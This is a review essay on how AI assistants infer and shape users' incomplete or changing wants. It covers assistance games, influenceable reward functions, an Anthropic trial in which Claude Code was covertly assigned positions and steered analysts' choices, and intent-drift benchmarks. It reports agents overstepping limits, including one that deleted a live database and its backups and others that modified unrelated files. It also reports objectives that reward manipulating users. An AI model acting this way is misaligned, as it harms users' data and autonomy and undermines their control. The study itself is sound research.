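The researchers did not include an assistant trained with RLHF, because it is hard to say whether a single move, such as a step to the left, is helpful.

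Sixteen people also each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player, in varying orders. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had put several blocks in the wrong place and the person broke one or two, it would break the others.

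This is good evidence that an assistant can help with a definite goal that it has to find among an enormous number of possibilities. But the researchers assigned each participant a house, which the game displayed as a transparent blueprint and which the participant had already built once for practice. They took the plans from an earlier project in which people could build any house they liked, but used only the finished buildings. Someone in that project may have decided to add a tower after seeing the roof, whereas in the assistance game the tower is part of *θ* from the first block.

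Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task by the end of the conversation. The choice of simulated user seems to matter. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that assistants improved more when the simulated user was a model trained on real users' messages than when it was a model only instructed to play a user. Using a larger model for the role-play did not help significantly.

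A more realistic user would still have a latent intent if the task was written before the conversation began. Other work makes similar assumptions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person with a fixed target shape in mind builds with blocks alongside a robot. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change in every round but fixes the whole sequence before the game starts. The assistant therefore has to keep up with changes it cannot cause.

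### Wants that the machine can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues had already developed a model without this restriction in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, *θ* includes anything that affects how someone evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's action can change *θ* as well as the outside world.

In one of their examples, a machine can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them, and he scores the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further one +100. If the machine stops, he returns to his original views. The best policy depends on whether it is scored by Bob with his original views or by Bob as a conspiracy theorist.

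Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might give the machine. The table shows five of them.

| Objective | Which evaluation counts | What the machine does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob's at each moment | Converts him if it has at least three steps, since −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final reward | Bob's at the end, applied to everything that happened | Converts him even if it has only one step |
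| Initial reward | Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob's at each moment, but his views must develop as they would have without the machine | Does nothing |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every evaluation Bob could come to have, none of which may favour inaction | Does nothing |

The first two objectives allow a system to influence its user. Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommendation systems that maximise clicks. They compare final reward to RLHF, in which people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

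Initial reward looks safer because the machine gains nothing from changing Bob's later evaluations. But maximising it can lock people into their present views or change them in ways they will regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A machine that maximises his initial reward will encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him, however miserable he is.

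The remaining three objectives also have problems. If the machine uses the evaluations a person would have had without it, it cannot help him improve them, and it might still push Derek into poetry. If it considers only the next step, it may choose clickbait, which gets a click immediately but loses the user's trust later. If the designer chooses one evaluation as the correct one, the designer has to justify that choice.

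The two cautious objectives protect Bob, but they can also block useful help. Suppose the machine plays symphonies to the student who wanted to learn to appreciate classical music. She might score the first one −100 out of boredom and later ones +100, the same numbers as in Bob's case. Under either cautious objective, the machine would play her nothing. Carroll and colleagues also observe that influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure, and conclude that the structure alone may not be enough to identify the right objective.

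Unlike Bob, the student has asked to change. The model can represent this only indirectly, through the scores the student gives to the machine's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a later version could let people evaluate the changes directly. This would help in the student's case, though many people have no view about a change until it has happened.

Better data about Bob would not solve the problem, because the model already assumes that the machine has full information about his possible evaluations and what would cause each one. This assumption is doubtful for the man with the guest list. The model gives a person a complete set of scores at every moment, but he has not yet ranked the two dinners, and equal scores would wrongly represent him as indifferent. The model also defines influence as any departure from how his wants would have developed if the machine had done nothing.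 A fair question that helped him decide would therefore count as influence, and an assistant under the constrained objective might have to avoid asking it.

### Looking behind the preference

All eight objectives use someone's evaluations as the standard, and differ mainly in whose evaluations count and when. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) questions this approach by criticising views on which an AI system is aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible. The paper argues that these views wrongly treat preferences as basic, when people's preferences depend on their values and reasons.

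Suppose the man prefers a family dinner because he believes that crowds tire his mother. A ranking of the two dinners records his preference but not his reason. If she has been telling everyone how much she misses her colleagues, an assistant that knows only the ranking will still book the family dinner, while one that also knows his reason can tell him about her remarks and let him reconsider.

A defender of preferences could reply that the assistant should have satisfied the man's deeper preference for pleasing his mother. This reply works here, but the assistant then needs a way to decide which preferences have authority over others. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that preferences exist at several levels and that people construct them through interaction. It argues that if satisfying expressed preferences is the only standard, we can't distinguish a system that respects people's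 agency from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, rather than preferences, and that the people affected should agree on these standards. This would help with the guest list. A good human assistant would describe both dinners fairly, without slanting the wording to save himself work, and we can judge him by that standard even if his employer has no preference yet. But people would still have to agree on what counts as a fair description, and the standard would not determine who should come.

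### Putting the changes into the parameters

A defender of assistance games can reply that *θ* can contain any information about the person, not just a fixed list of wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), for instance, includes in *θ* the limits of a person's rationality as well as her tastes. *θ* could also include a rule for how her wants respond to experience. The rule could stay the same while her wants changed, so the original definition would still apply.

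*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach and replaces *θ* with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to "vanilla cake for 12" and then add "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. A language model proposes possible sets of goals as the conversation develops and removes those that no longer seem likely. In one version, it also compares the sets in pairs, and the program keeps those that win often enough.

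Ma and colleagues tested this method in grocery shopping, household robotics and coding, and report that it followed users' wishes better than assistants that did not track goals explicitly. The conversations were synthetic and based on profiles of imaginary users, so the tests provide little evidence about how the method works with people who change their minds. Still, it does not need a complete list of goals at the start.

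It is less helpful for deciding which changes an assistant should encourage. Ma and colleagues define the reward as the number of current goals the assistant satisfies. An assistant that could influence the shopper's goals might therefore get the most reward by suggesting many easy ones. A designer could choose a different reward, but would then have to decide whose evaluation should count. Carroll and colleagues face the same choice, and note that including *θ* in the description of the situation does not settle it.

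The richer parameters could describe the man with the guest list perfectly. They might include the rule that he will choose the family if asked about the family, and the party if asked about the colleagues. An assistant that knew this rule could predict his answer to either question but would still have to choose which one to ask. If the man had views about how he wanted to reach decisions, the parameters could include those too, and those views might rule out both questions as leading. But he may have no such views, or they may allow several fair questions that lead to different dinners.

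An assistant that does not know the rule could at least look for signs that the man is undecided by asking about the family in one message and about the colleagues in another. If he says yes to both, he has probably not decided. However, the second question would add another penalty of 0.1, and he might give consistent answers only because he remembers his first answer.

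## People who settle what they want while working with a language model

A developer whose product sends thousands of requests to a language model cannot read every answer, so she writes automatic tests. A test might be a few lines of code that count the items in a list, or a request for a second language model to judge whether an answer is polite. For *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners develop such tests, and found that the practitioners worked out what a good answer was partly by judging answers.

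The practitioners used EvalGen, a tool the researchers had built. It suggests criteria based on the developer's instructions to the model and writes several candidate tests for each criterion. The developer marks a sample of answers as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests that best match her marks. In the study, the model had to pick out well-known people, places and organisations from tweets.

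This procedure works best if the developer's marks reveal a standard she already has. But the participants had to grade answers to find the criteria they needed for grading. They added criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of mistake. They also reinterpreted existing criteria to suit what the model tended to produce, and sometimes changed earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues coined the term *criteria drift* for this.

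Suppose a developer has told the model not to list hashtags. A tweet contains "#Nike" and the model lists "Nike", so she must decide whether this breaks her rule. She may realise that she only wanted to exclude phrases like "#throwback", a purpose she had all along. But suppose she also insisted on complete lists at first, then accepted incomplete ones after seeing that the model rarely produced anything better. She has then lowered her standard towards what the model can do, which will raise its score on tests based on her final marks.

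Shankar and colleagues also suggest that some criteria depend on the particular answers a person sees. If so, two developers with the same aim could end up with different tests. The study had only nine participants and no comparison group, so it cannot establish this. In their proposal for recording goals, Molinaro and colleagues cite later research which found that AI systems shape people's requirements in ways those people do not always recognise. To measure such an effect, researchers have to randomly vary the system's responses.

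### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a trial that did this. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Working with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, each participant spent about an hour evaluating an advisory programme for the farms of a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end it.

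The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had been assigned a side.

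*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes several of the paired options. *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report from Obozrevatel, gives the rate of agreement for each decision.

| Decision | Analysts who chose the option the agent favoured |
|---|---|
| Measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield per operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the data | 90% |
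| Compare farms' levels of productivity, with adjustments, or compare how much they changed | 82% |
| Assess the programme for all members or only for enrolled farms | 81% |

On average, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option that was, so an analyst who ignored the agent would have matched it 50% of the time, however strong her own preferences were. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. If nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent, about 72% of the decisions would have been different had the coin landed the other way.

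Some analysts had taken a side before they heard the agent's argument. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, says that these analysts switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. The agent therefore changed some analysts' existing views, although these may have been only slight preferences.

The agent was also randomly assigned a final recommendation to favour, but this had a smaller and less certain effect. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article, notes that the full comparison also included the option of prolonging the programme. The result was statistically significant before the researchers adjusted for differences between the analysts (*p* = 0.037),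 but not in their main model (*p* = 0.069).

By this stage, the analysts had an estimate of the programme's effect, and the task said that the programme had to raise productivity by 3–4% to be worthwhile. This left less for the agent to argue about. But the estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. Knowing only which way the agent leaned on those decisions was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent may therefore have affected the conclusion mostly through choices that looked like technical preliminaries. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the 82% figure needs testing on new data.

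The researchers made the leans strong so that they could measure them, and an agent that presented both options would probably have had less influence. They registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Another 11 analysts worked without an agent, and six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. But these 11 had chosen to work alone and were less experienced on average, so we can't tell from them what the others would have done without Claude.

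### What the analysts said about their reasons

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify those decisions, 77% repeated points the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Mediafax reports that 52% of those who completed the final questionnaire considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced this group about as much as it had influenced those who gave it the leading role.

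The analysts who did not mention the agent were not necessarily hiding its influence or unaware of it. Someone who is asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally explain the measure's merits. If she had learned the argument from a textbook, she would probably not mention the textbook either. TecnoAndroid adds that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument is not in itself a loss of intellectual autonomy.

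That is a fair defence of each analyst's choice, but it is less reassuring about the results as a whole, because many of the same people would apparently have given equally good reasons for the other option if the coin had landed differently. An analyst can answer Anscombe's question "Why?" well after hearing a proper case for only one side. An assistant that asked for her reasons to check that a choice was really hers would therefore learn little from the answer.

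Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether participants were persuaded or just went along. In a follow-up a week later, researchers could argue for the other option without the agent present. Analysts who had been persuaded should resist somewhat, while those who had gone along to save time would have little reason to. The difference matters for modelling intention because an analyst who went along may have followed the agent's suggestion without deciding for herself.

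### Choosing a goal or a method

The experimenters set the analysts' overall goal, which was to find out whether the programme worked and advise the cooperative. The agent seems to have affected only the means to that goal in the decision between comparing levels and comparing changes, since both are ways of estimating what the programme did.

The choice of measure, by contrast, partly decides what it means for the programme to work. Suppose the advisers persuade farmers to buy much more fertiliser. The programme may look successful if the analyst measures yield per hectare, and useless if she measures yield per euro the farmers spend. Similarly, she is asking a different question if she includes all members than if she includes only the farms that enrolled. In both cases she makes a vague end more specific, which Richardson considered a way of deliberating about ends.

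Analysts followed the agent most often on the measure of productivity and least often on which farms to include. Both choices help define the goal, so the agreement rates don't separate decisions about the goal from decisions about how to reach it. The trial therefore gives some evidence that an agent can influence what people count as success, as well as how they try to achieve it.

But the analysts were defining success for an imaginary cooperative. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), the company's summary of the trial, notes that such decisions often depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them. An analyst with no stake in the farms may have had few relevant values to bring, and so little reason to argue. The man planning his mother's birthday would have to live with the wrong guest list. The trial doesn't show whether he would resist an assistant's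 suggestions more than the analysts did, or give in sooner because he has no professional training in the matter.

People who make most of the planning decisions when working with an agent may still not control all of the goals. In June 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. But a choice that affects the goal, such as the choice between two measures of yield, can easily come up in the middle of the coding, where it looks like a detail of execution.

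An agent can also have leanings that nobody gave it. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave AI agents medical data to analyse and changed only the description of what patients had been exposed to, such as alcohol, a vaccine or an unnamed "exposure X". The description affected the agents' results. In a further test with GLM-5.2, the researchers signalled more clearly which analysis they wanted, and the results for the vaccine moved closer to the others. Users who know what they want can reduce an agent's influence by saying so. The agent is most likely to affect the goals of users who are still deciding and so cannot do this.

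### Training a model to help someone decide

Researchers have trained language models to work with users whose requests are incomplete. CollabLLM (Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem with rewarding a model for each reply separately. If someone asks for an essay on optimism, the model gets a better immediate score for writing one than for asking who will read it, even when asking would avoid several rounds of corrections.

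CollabLLM instead scores each candidate reply by simulating how the conversation might continue after it, with a second language model playing the user. It estimates whether the task would succeed, how much effort it would take and how well the two sides would work together. Training makes the assistant model more likely to give replies that lead to better conversations.

The researchers tested CollabLLM on writing documents, coding and mathematics. On average, it performed 18.5% better on the tasks than the comparison models, and language models acting as judges rated its interactivity 46.3% higher. In a study with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6% and people spent 10.4% less time. But CollabLLM was trained with a simulated user that had a definite task to complete, so it learned mainly to uncover information the user already had.

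DiscoverLLM (Kim and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at users who don't yet know what they want. Asking someone what tone she wants for a poem achieves little if she has no idea, but she might recognise the right tone when she sees two drafts. The researchers built a simulated user with a hierarchy of wants, from vague at the top to specific at the bottom. At first the simulated user can express only the vague ones. When the language model offers something relevant, the simulated user can express a more specific want, and the model earns a reward based on how concrete the wants have become.

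For instance, the simulated user might ask for a poem about the sea. If the model offers a storm, a harbour and a lighthouse, the user might discover that it wants the lighthouse, and then a lonely keeper. A model trained this way learns to offer several options while the user's wants are unclear and to refine one once they are clearer. In tests on creative writing, technical writing and drawing, it performed over 10% better than comparison models and shortened conversations by up to 40%. It also improved participants' satisfaction and efficiency in a study with 75 people.

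This simulated user is a better model of an undecided person than one that knows all its wants from the start. But the branches of the hierarchy exist before the conversation, and the assistant only opens them. If the lonely keeper is at the bottom, a charming harbour scene will not make the simulated user want a harbour instead. A real person might choose either, depending on which she saw first. What the simulated user can say is indeterminate, but the researchers can still check its final answer against the hierarchy.

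Satisfaction is not a good substitute for that check with real users. Many of the analysts in the coin-flip trial were happy to call a recommendation their own when the agent had shaped it, and people steered towards the harbour might be equally satisfied. Applying the reward directly to conversations with people could also cause trouble, because an assistant rewarded for making wants concrete has an incentive to hurry a user who would do better to keep thinking.

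A suggestion may even make it harder to find out that someone is undecided. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi, in which 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and always had the option of saying they didn't know. They chose that option far less often when they saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. These questions had correct answers, so the result may not carry over to wants. If it does, users will give fewer replies like "I haven't decided" when an assistant opens with a suggestion.

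### What 198 systems keep track of

An assistant could limit some of this damage by tracking which wants are tentative and where each want came from. In a November 2026 review that distinguished three kinds of gap in a request, Ram and colleagues found that systems rarely do either. They selected 198 systems for open-ended work, such as writing, programming and design, from 1,352 research papers published since 2016. Two of the researchers independently coded a quarter of the papers, resolved their disagreements and divided up the rest.

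The systems in the review almost never distinguished tentative preferences from commitments. One of them, ImaginationVellum, generates images from the sketches and paths a designer draws on a canvas, and the images she picks affect the next round. She may pick an image because she wants it in the finished design, or only to see where it leads. A program that treats both picks as instructions will keep building on an idea she meant to try briefly.

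The systems also seldom recorded who had contributed which part of a want. Ram and colleagues distinguish wants that come from the user, from the system and from both together. They point out that a system can take the initiative by asking a clarifying question without shaping what the user wants. It can also shape what she wants by silently filling in a default, without taking the initiative. The point about defaults is especially useful, because the user can't object to a choice she wasn't told about. The point about clarifying questions is true only if she already has an answer, and the man with the undecided guest list did not.

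Recording who contributed what is difficult. Ram and colleagues classify who determines the want that a system acts on, but leave aside how the user's own attitudes arose. Suppose an analyst accepts the agent's argument for measuring yield per hectare and then types the instruction herself. A log of instructions would show only her contribution. Detecting the agent's part would also require a record of the earlier conversation, including what the agent said about the alternative.

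Some of the reviewed systems preserve part of this history. HistoryPalette keeps every earlier version of the user's work for her to return to, and Stylette turns a request about the look of a web page into a set of values the user can inspect. But an earlier version shows what the user made, not whether she was committed to it. The review, in which one person coded most of the papers, covers research prototypes from a particular group of conferences and journals, so we cannot tell from it how common such records are in commercial products.

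### A record of goals that users can correct

Molinaro and colleagues at Microsoft propose a record of goals that would address both omissions. In their sketch, a worker's goals form a network, with solid outlines around the goals she has endorsed and dotted outlines around those the system has inferred. She could open any goal to see details such as who is involved and why it matters.

Such a record would help with requests that look complete. A worker who asks for a summary of a report may need one format for tomorrow's meeting and another for a funding proposal. If the record showed which one the summary was for, the assistant would not have to ask. The record could also change how researchers judge assistants. They now count it as a failure when a worker drops a project halfway through, but they might count it as a success if the record showed that she had found a more important goal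 with the assistant's help.

Molinaro and colleagues want people to write and endorse the goals themselves, with the system proposing candidates. They cite a study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set than on goals an AI system had generated, even when the generated goals were equally relevant and better formulated. People also felt less ownership of the generated goals. But the analysts in Anthropic's trial often felt ownership of recommendations the agent had influenced, perhaps because it offered arguments while they worked rather than finished goals. A solid outline could therefore mean either that a worker had thought a goal through or that she had accepted it without noticing where it came from. The outline would be more informative if the record included the system's original proposal beside it.

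Keeping the record up to date is also a problem. In *SPEAR*, a position paper about aligning agents with people through interaction, Long and Chilton (2026) imagine a traveller in New York who tells a booking agent she will accept a less convenient airport if it saves her at least 100 dollars. If the agent records this and she keeps accepting its choices, a remark about one trip becomes a general rule. They suggest that the agent should ask whether to keep the rule for future trips. This would help, but a worker with hundreds of recorded goals would soon tire of such questions.

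Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge several of these difficulties. The system may infer the wrong goals because it often lacks information about people's priorities and constraints. People say they value setting their own goals at work, but many do not regularly reflect on their priorities, so they may not maintain the record. The proposal also raises serious questions of privacy and governance, such as who can see the goals and how an organisation may use them. A woman wondering whether to leave her team would be unwise to write this down where her manager could read it, and she might also object if the system inferred it from her calendar. The record would then be least reliable about goals she was still deciding on.

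## Language-model agents given incomplete or changing requests

Even a user who knows what she wants can lose an agent by explaining it bit by bit and changing parts of it on the way. Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that language models can lose track of a task when a user reveals it gradually. In 2026, Tack and colleagues added revisions and switches between tasks. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, studied a more specific failure, which they call *intent drift*: wants that the user has withdrawn or replaced still influence what the agent produces. (An agent that wanders from an objective nobody has changed has a different problem.)

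### Adding, deleting and replacing

The IntentFlux benchmark treats a request as a set of separate items that the user can add to, delete from or replace. Its developers took tasks that software can already grade, such as writing code, solving maths problems and querying databases, and spread each one over a conversation with several edits. The original grader then scored the agent's answer against the items that remained at the end.

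In an invented example, a sales manager asks an agent for a list of customers and edits her request as follows.

| Edit | Items in force afterwards |
|---|---|
| Opening request | Customers in Switzerland; total spending |
| Replace Switzerland with France | Customers in France; total spending |
| Add "newsletter subscribers only" | Customers in France; total spending; newsletter subscribers only |
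| Delete "newsletter subscribers only" | Customers in France; total spending |
| Add "biggest spenders first" | Customers in France; total spending; biggest spenders first |

She then asks for the list without repeating what should be in it. The agent fails if it includes only subscribers, which was correct two edits earlier. It must also drop any earlier decision that depended on Switzerland, such as giving the totals in francs.

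IntentFlux contains replaced values, such as Switzerland, and withdrawn constraints, such as the one about subscribers. The researchers included a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grade. A language model played the user.

Eight models attempted 125 tasks in four versions. In one version, the model received the complete final request in a single message. In the other three, the request changed during the conversation, with up to one, three or five replaced values for each item and up to the same number of withdrawn constraints. The table shows the proportion of tasks each model got fully right.

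| Model | Told directly | Few changes | More changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.240 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.584 | 0.368 | 0.376 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.264 |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.576 | 0.368 | 0.304 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.264 | 0.224 |
| HY3 | 0.592 | 0.328 | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 0.640 | 0.448 | 0.312 | 0.192 |
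| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.592 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.232 |

The scores in the "told directly" column are close to the practical maximum, although they look mediocre. In 42 of the tasks, the model had to describe data or summarise documents, where full marks were very hard to get and Gemini 3.5 Flash never got them. Of the other 83 tasks, it solved 79 when told directly and only 33 after many changes.

### Length, scattered information and outdated wants

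Zhang and colleagues tested whether a long conversation would do the same harm without any changes to the request. They gave Qwen3.5-122B the final request in the first message, then sent messages confirming that nothing had changed until the conversation was as long as the one with edits. The scores are averages with partial credit, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. The model scored 0.778 when told directly, 0.734 in the long conversation without changes and 0.469 in the one with changes. Length alone therefore explains little of the overall loss. Maths problems were an exception, since the model's score on them fell from 0.952 when told directly to 0.667 in both long conversations.

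This control leaves another explanation open. In the conversations with changes, the model also had to piece the request together from many messages, which Laban and colleagues had found difficult even when the user withdrew nothing. Zhang and colleagues read through the agents' work and found that agents often did leave out items the user had deleted. In one group of tool-use tasks, a common mistake was putting a new value in the wrong place. IntentFlux is good evidence that models handle changing requests badly, but intent drift in the strict sense is probably only part of the reason.

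The researchers also built a partial remedy, StateForge. After each message, a language model updates a list of the requirements still in force, removing anything the user has withdrawn and any conclusions that depended on it, such as the decision to use francs. The agent sees this list before it answers. The next table gives Qwen3.5-122B's average scores, with partial credit, on the medium-difficulty conversations.

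| What the agent had to work from | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| The conversation, with older parts summarised | 0.354 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a correct list | 0.549 |
| The final request in a single message | 0.778 |

It is unclear whether the list itself made the difference. In a separate rerun, StateForge scored 0.428, too close to tell apart from the 0.441 scored by a plain recap that used as many model calls and as much text.

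I find the score with the correct list more interesting, because the agent had an exact statement of what the user wanted and still did much worse than an agent that had never seen the old versions. The record of goals that Molinaro and colleagues propose might therefore work better if it sometimes replaced the earlier conversation instead of being added to it.

Users can help by restating their whole request after changing it. In a further test, the agent acted in simulated services such as food delivery. Changes to the request lowered its average score from 0.697 to 0.594, but the score was 0.720 when the user restated the whole request at the end. The agent completed 19% of tasks perfectly in all three conditions, so the restatement seems to have helped it get more parts of tasks right without completing more tasks perfectly.

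### A user with limited patience

The users in IntentFlux announce every change. *Beyond Oracle Communication*, by a separate team (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026), removes these announcements in a benchmark called Drift-Bench++. Its tasks are online shopping and customer service, where the agent changes retail orders or airline bookings. The user's opening message is always flawed. For example, one simulated shopper wants jeans for under 20 dollars but asks only for options that fit her budget, so 25 products match instead of 14.

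The agent can ask what she means, but her patience is limited, normally to ten points. Each question uses two points and each rejected proposal uses four, while searching the shop uses none. After three questions and one rejected proposal, she has no points left and the agent must submit its best guess. In the assistance games described earlier, a question reduced the reward slightly, but the assistant could always ask another.

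The user may also change what she wants without saying so. Some changes become possible as her patience runs down. Others can happen when the agent asks about something she could reconsider. A user with a "rational" personality then has a 20% chance of changing her mind, compared with 80% for a "dependent" one.

In one shopping episode, a user wanted hair extensions for under 120 dollars but didn't state the amount. The agent asked about her budget and what she meant by "natural hair". She answered both questions, and after the exchange she also wanted the materials to be of good quality. The agent then tried to buy from the wrong page and lost four points. She dropped the new requirement before the agent's next attempt, which succeeded, and the agent never learned of either change.

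The next table shows scores out of 100 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a "rational" user. Scores on the shopping tasks include partial credit. One agent could not ask questions, and another had instructions to ask when unsure. A third also wrote itself lessons about which questions had been worth asking in earlier tasks.

| Task set | Could not ask | Asked when unsure | Learned what to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
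| Online shopping | 52.5 | 54.8 | 58.0 |
| Retail orders | 49.9 | 67.6 | 71.4 |
| Airline bookings | 46.6 | 55.3 | 59.5 |

Asking clarifying questions helped most with retail orders and hardly at all with shopping. One published method for choosing questions scored 45.6 on the shopping tasks, worse than not asking.

With the silent changes switched off, the agent that asked when unsure scored 62.5 on shopping, 86.9 on retail orders and 62.5 on airline bookings. Many of its failed retail answers would have been correct before the user's last change. This is more direct evidence than the IntentFlux scores that agents act on what a user used to want. But it seems a little harsh to blame the agent, since it hadn't been told about the change and could only find out by using up some of the user's patience.

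A successful result is also weak evidence that the agent knew what the user wanted. In shopping tasks with hidden requirements, the agent that asked when unsure got 19.2 points from episodes in which it had uncovered every requirement and 31.4 from episodes in which it had missed at least one. In the latter episodes, it had guessed the missing requirements or the product happened to meet them.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether such misunderstandings occur outside simulations. They collected 16,596 sessions over ten weeks from a commercial agent platform, each with at least two user messages. They used two language models to judge whether later messages corrected or changed the original request. Of the sessions on which the judges strictly agreed, 23.7% contained a mismatch between the request and what the user wanted. The rate across all 16,596 sessions could differ, because the sessions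 on which the judges agreed may be unusually clear.

The judges also had to classify what had gone wrong from the messages, but the same message can have several explanations, as with the late thesis. If a user sees a red logo and writes "make it blue", she may have forgotten to mention the colour, changed her mind, or had no preference until she saw the red one.

### Agents that guess what was left out

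In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI studied requests that stay the same but lack something important. They took complete tasks from three existing benchmarks and removed details such as which file to use or what counts as a "top" customer. They ran agents on the shortened versions to see whether the missing details mattered, and kept 285 versions. Some agents could ask a simulated user questions. This user was a language model that had the original task.

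One of the three benchmarks, MCP-Atlas, tests whether agents can use a range of software tools. With the full instructions, five models each solved 87% to 100% of the selected tasks in at least one of three attempts. When two details were missing, they solved 36% to 44% without asking and 66% to 81% when they could ask. Claude Opus 4.5 improved the most, from 38.7% to 80.6%.

These figures are weak evidence of how often agents fail on ordinary requests, because the researchers chose tasks that the models could solve with full instructions and drew half of the MCP-Atlas set from versions that agents consistently failed without the missing details. The differences in how models asked questions are more informative. In a shorter article on the benchmark, Pu, Lee and Denton (2026) report that GPT-5.2 asked far more often than the others and gained less from each question, while Claude Opus 4.5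 and Gemini 3 Pro asked selectively. Agents could also do worse when a detail was vague than when it was missing. An agent told to use "the file" often picked one confidently, whereas an agent told nothing about a file might notice the gap and ask.

A confident guess is more dangerous when the agent can delete things. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which an agent that was reportedly working on a test version of PocketOS's systems deleted the company's live database and its backups.

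The study tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, in five combinations of agent and model, on 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a code repository. Each task had 32 versions of its instruction (2,208 in total), which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect shared or live systems. The right action was the same in every version of a task, and the agents could act without asking for permission.

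In 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required, though the paper's abstract gives this range for all runs. Only one version in 32 was fully explicit, so these rates apply to deliberately vague instructions. Agents made many more mistakes when a phrase like "the old one" could refer to several things. Wording that signalled serious consequences hardly made them more reluctant to act, which is worrying because a careful person would stop to check in such cases.

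Making agents ask for permission might not help much. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those actions may have been fine, but someone who approves nearly everything will probably approve some that aren't.

Agents can also take actions nobody requested while doing the task. According to *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases and created unrequested test or draft scripts in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. A leftover script is usually only a nuisance, but a programmer who asks an agent to move one file also wants it to leave the others alone, even if she doesn't say so.

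### Tests with an answer behind every request

IntentFlux, Drift-Bench++ and LHAW did not test the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the size of the losses may already be out of date. The simulated users in these tests have only definite wants, so higher scores would mean that agents had become better at finding and following wants of that kind.

The user in LHAW has the original task, and the maintenance tasks have a correct target even when the instruction fits several. In IntentFlux and Drift-Bench++, the user's wants change, but she moves directly from one complete set to another and is never undecided. Having a definite intent at every point makes grading possible, because software needs something to compare the answer with. IntentFlux and Drift-Bench++ both acknowledge that their methods suit tasks that divide into separate conditions, and Drift-Bench++ adds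 that highly open-ended tasks are harder to include.

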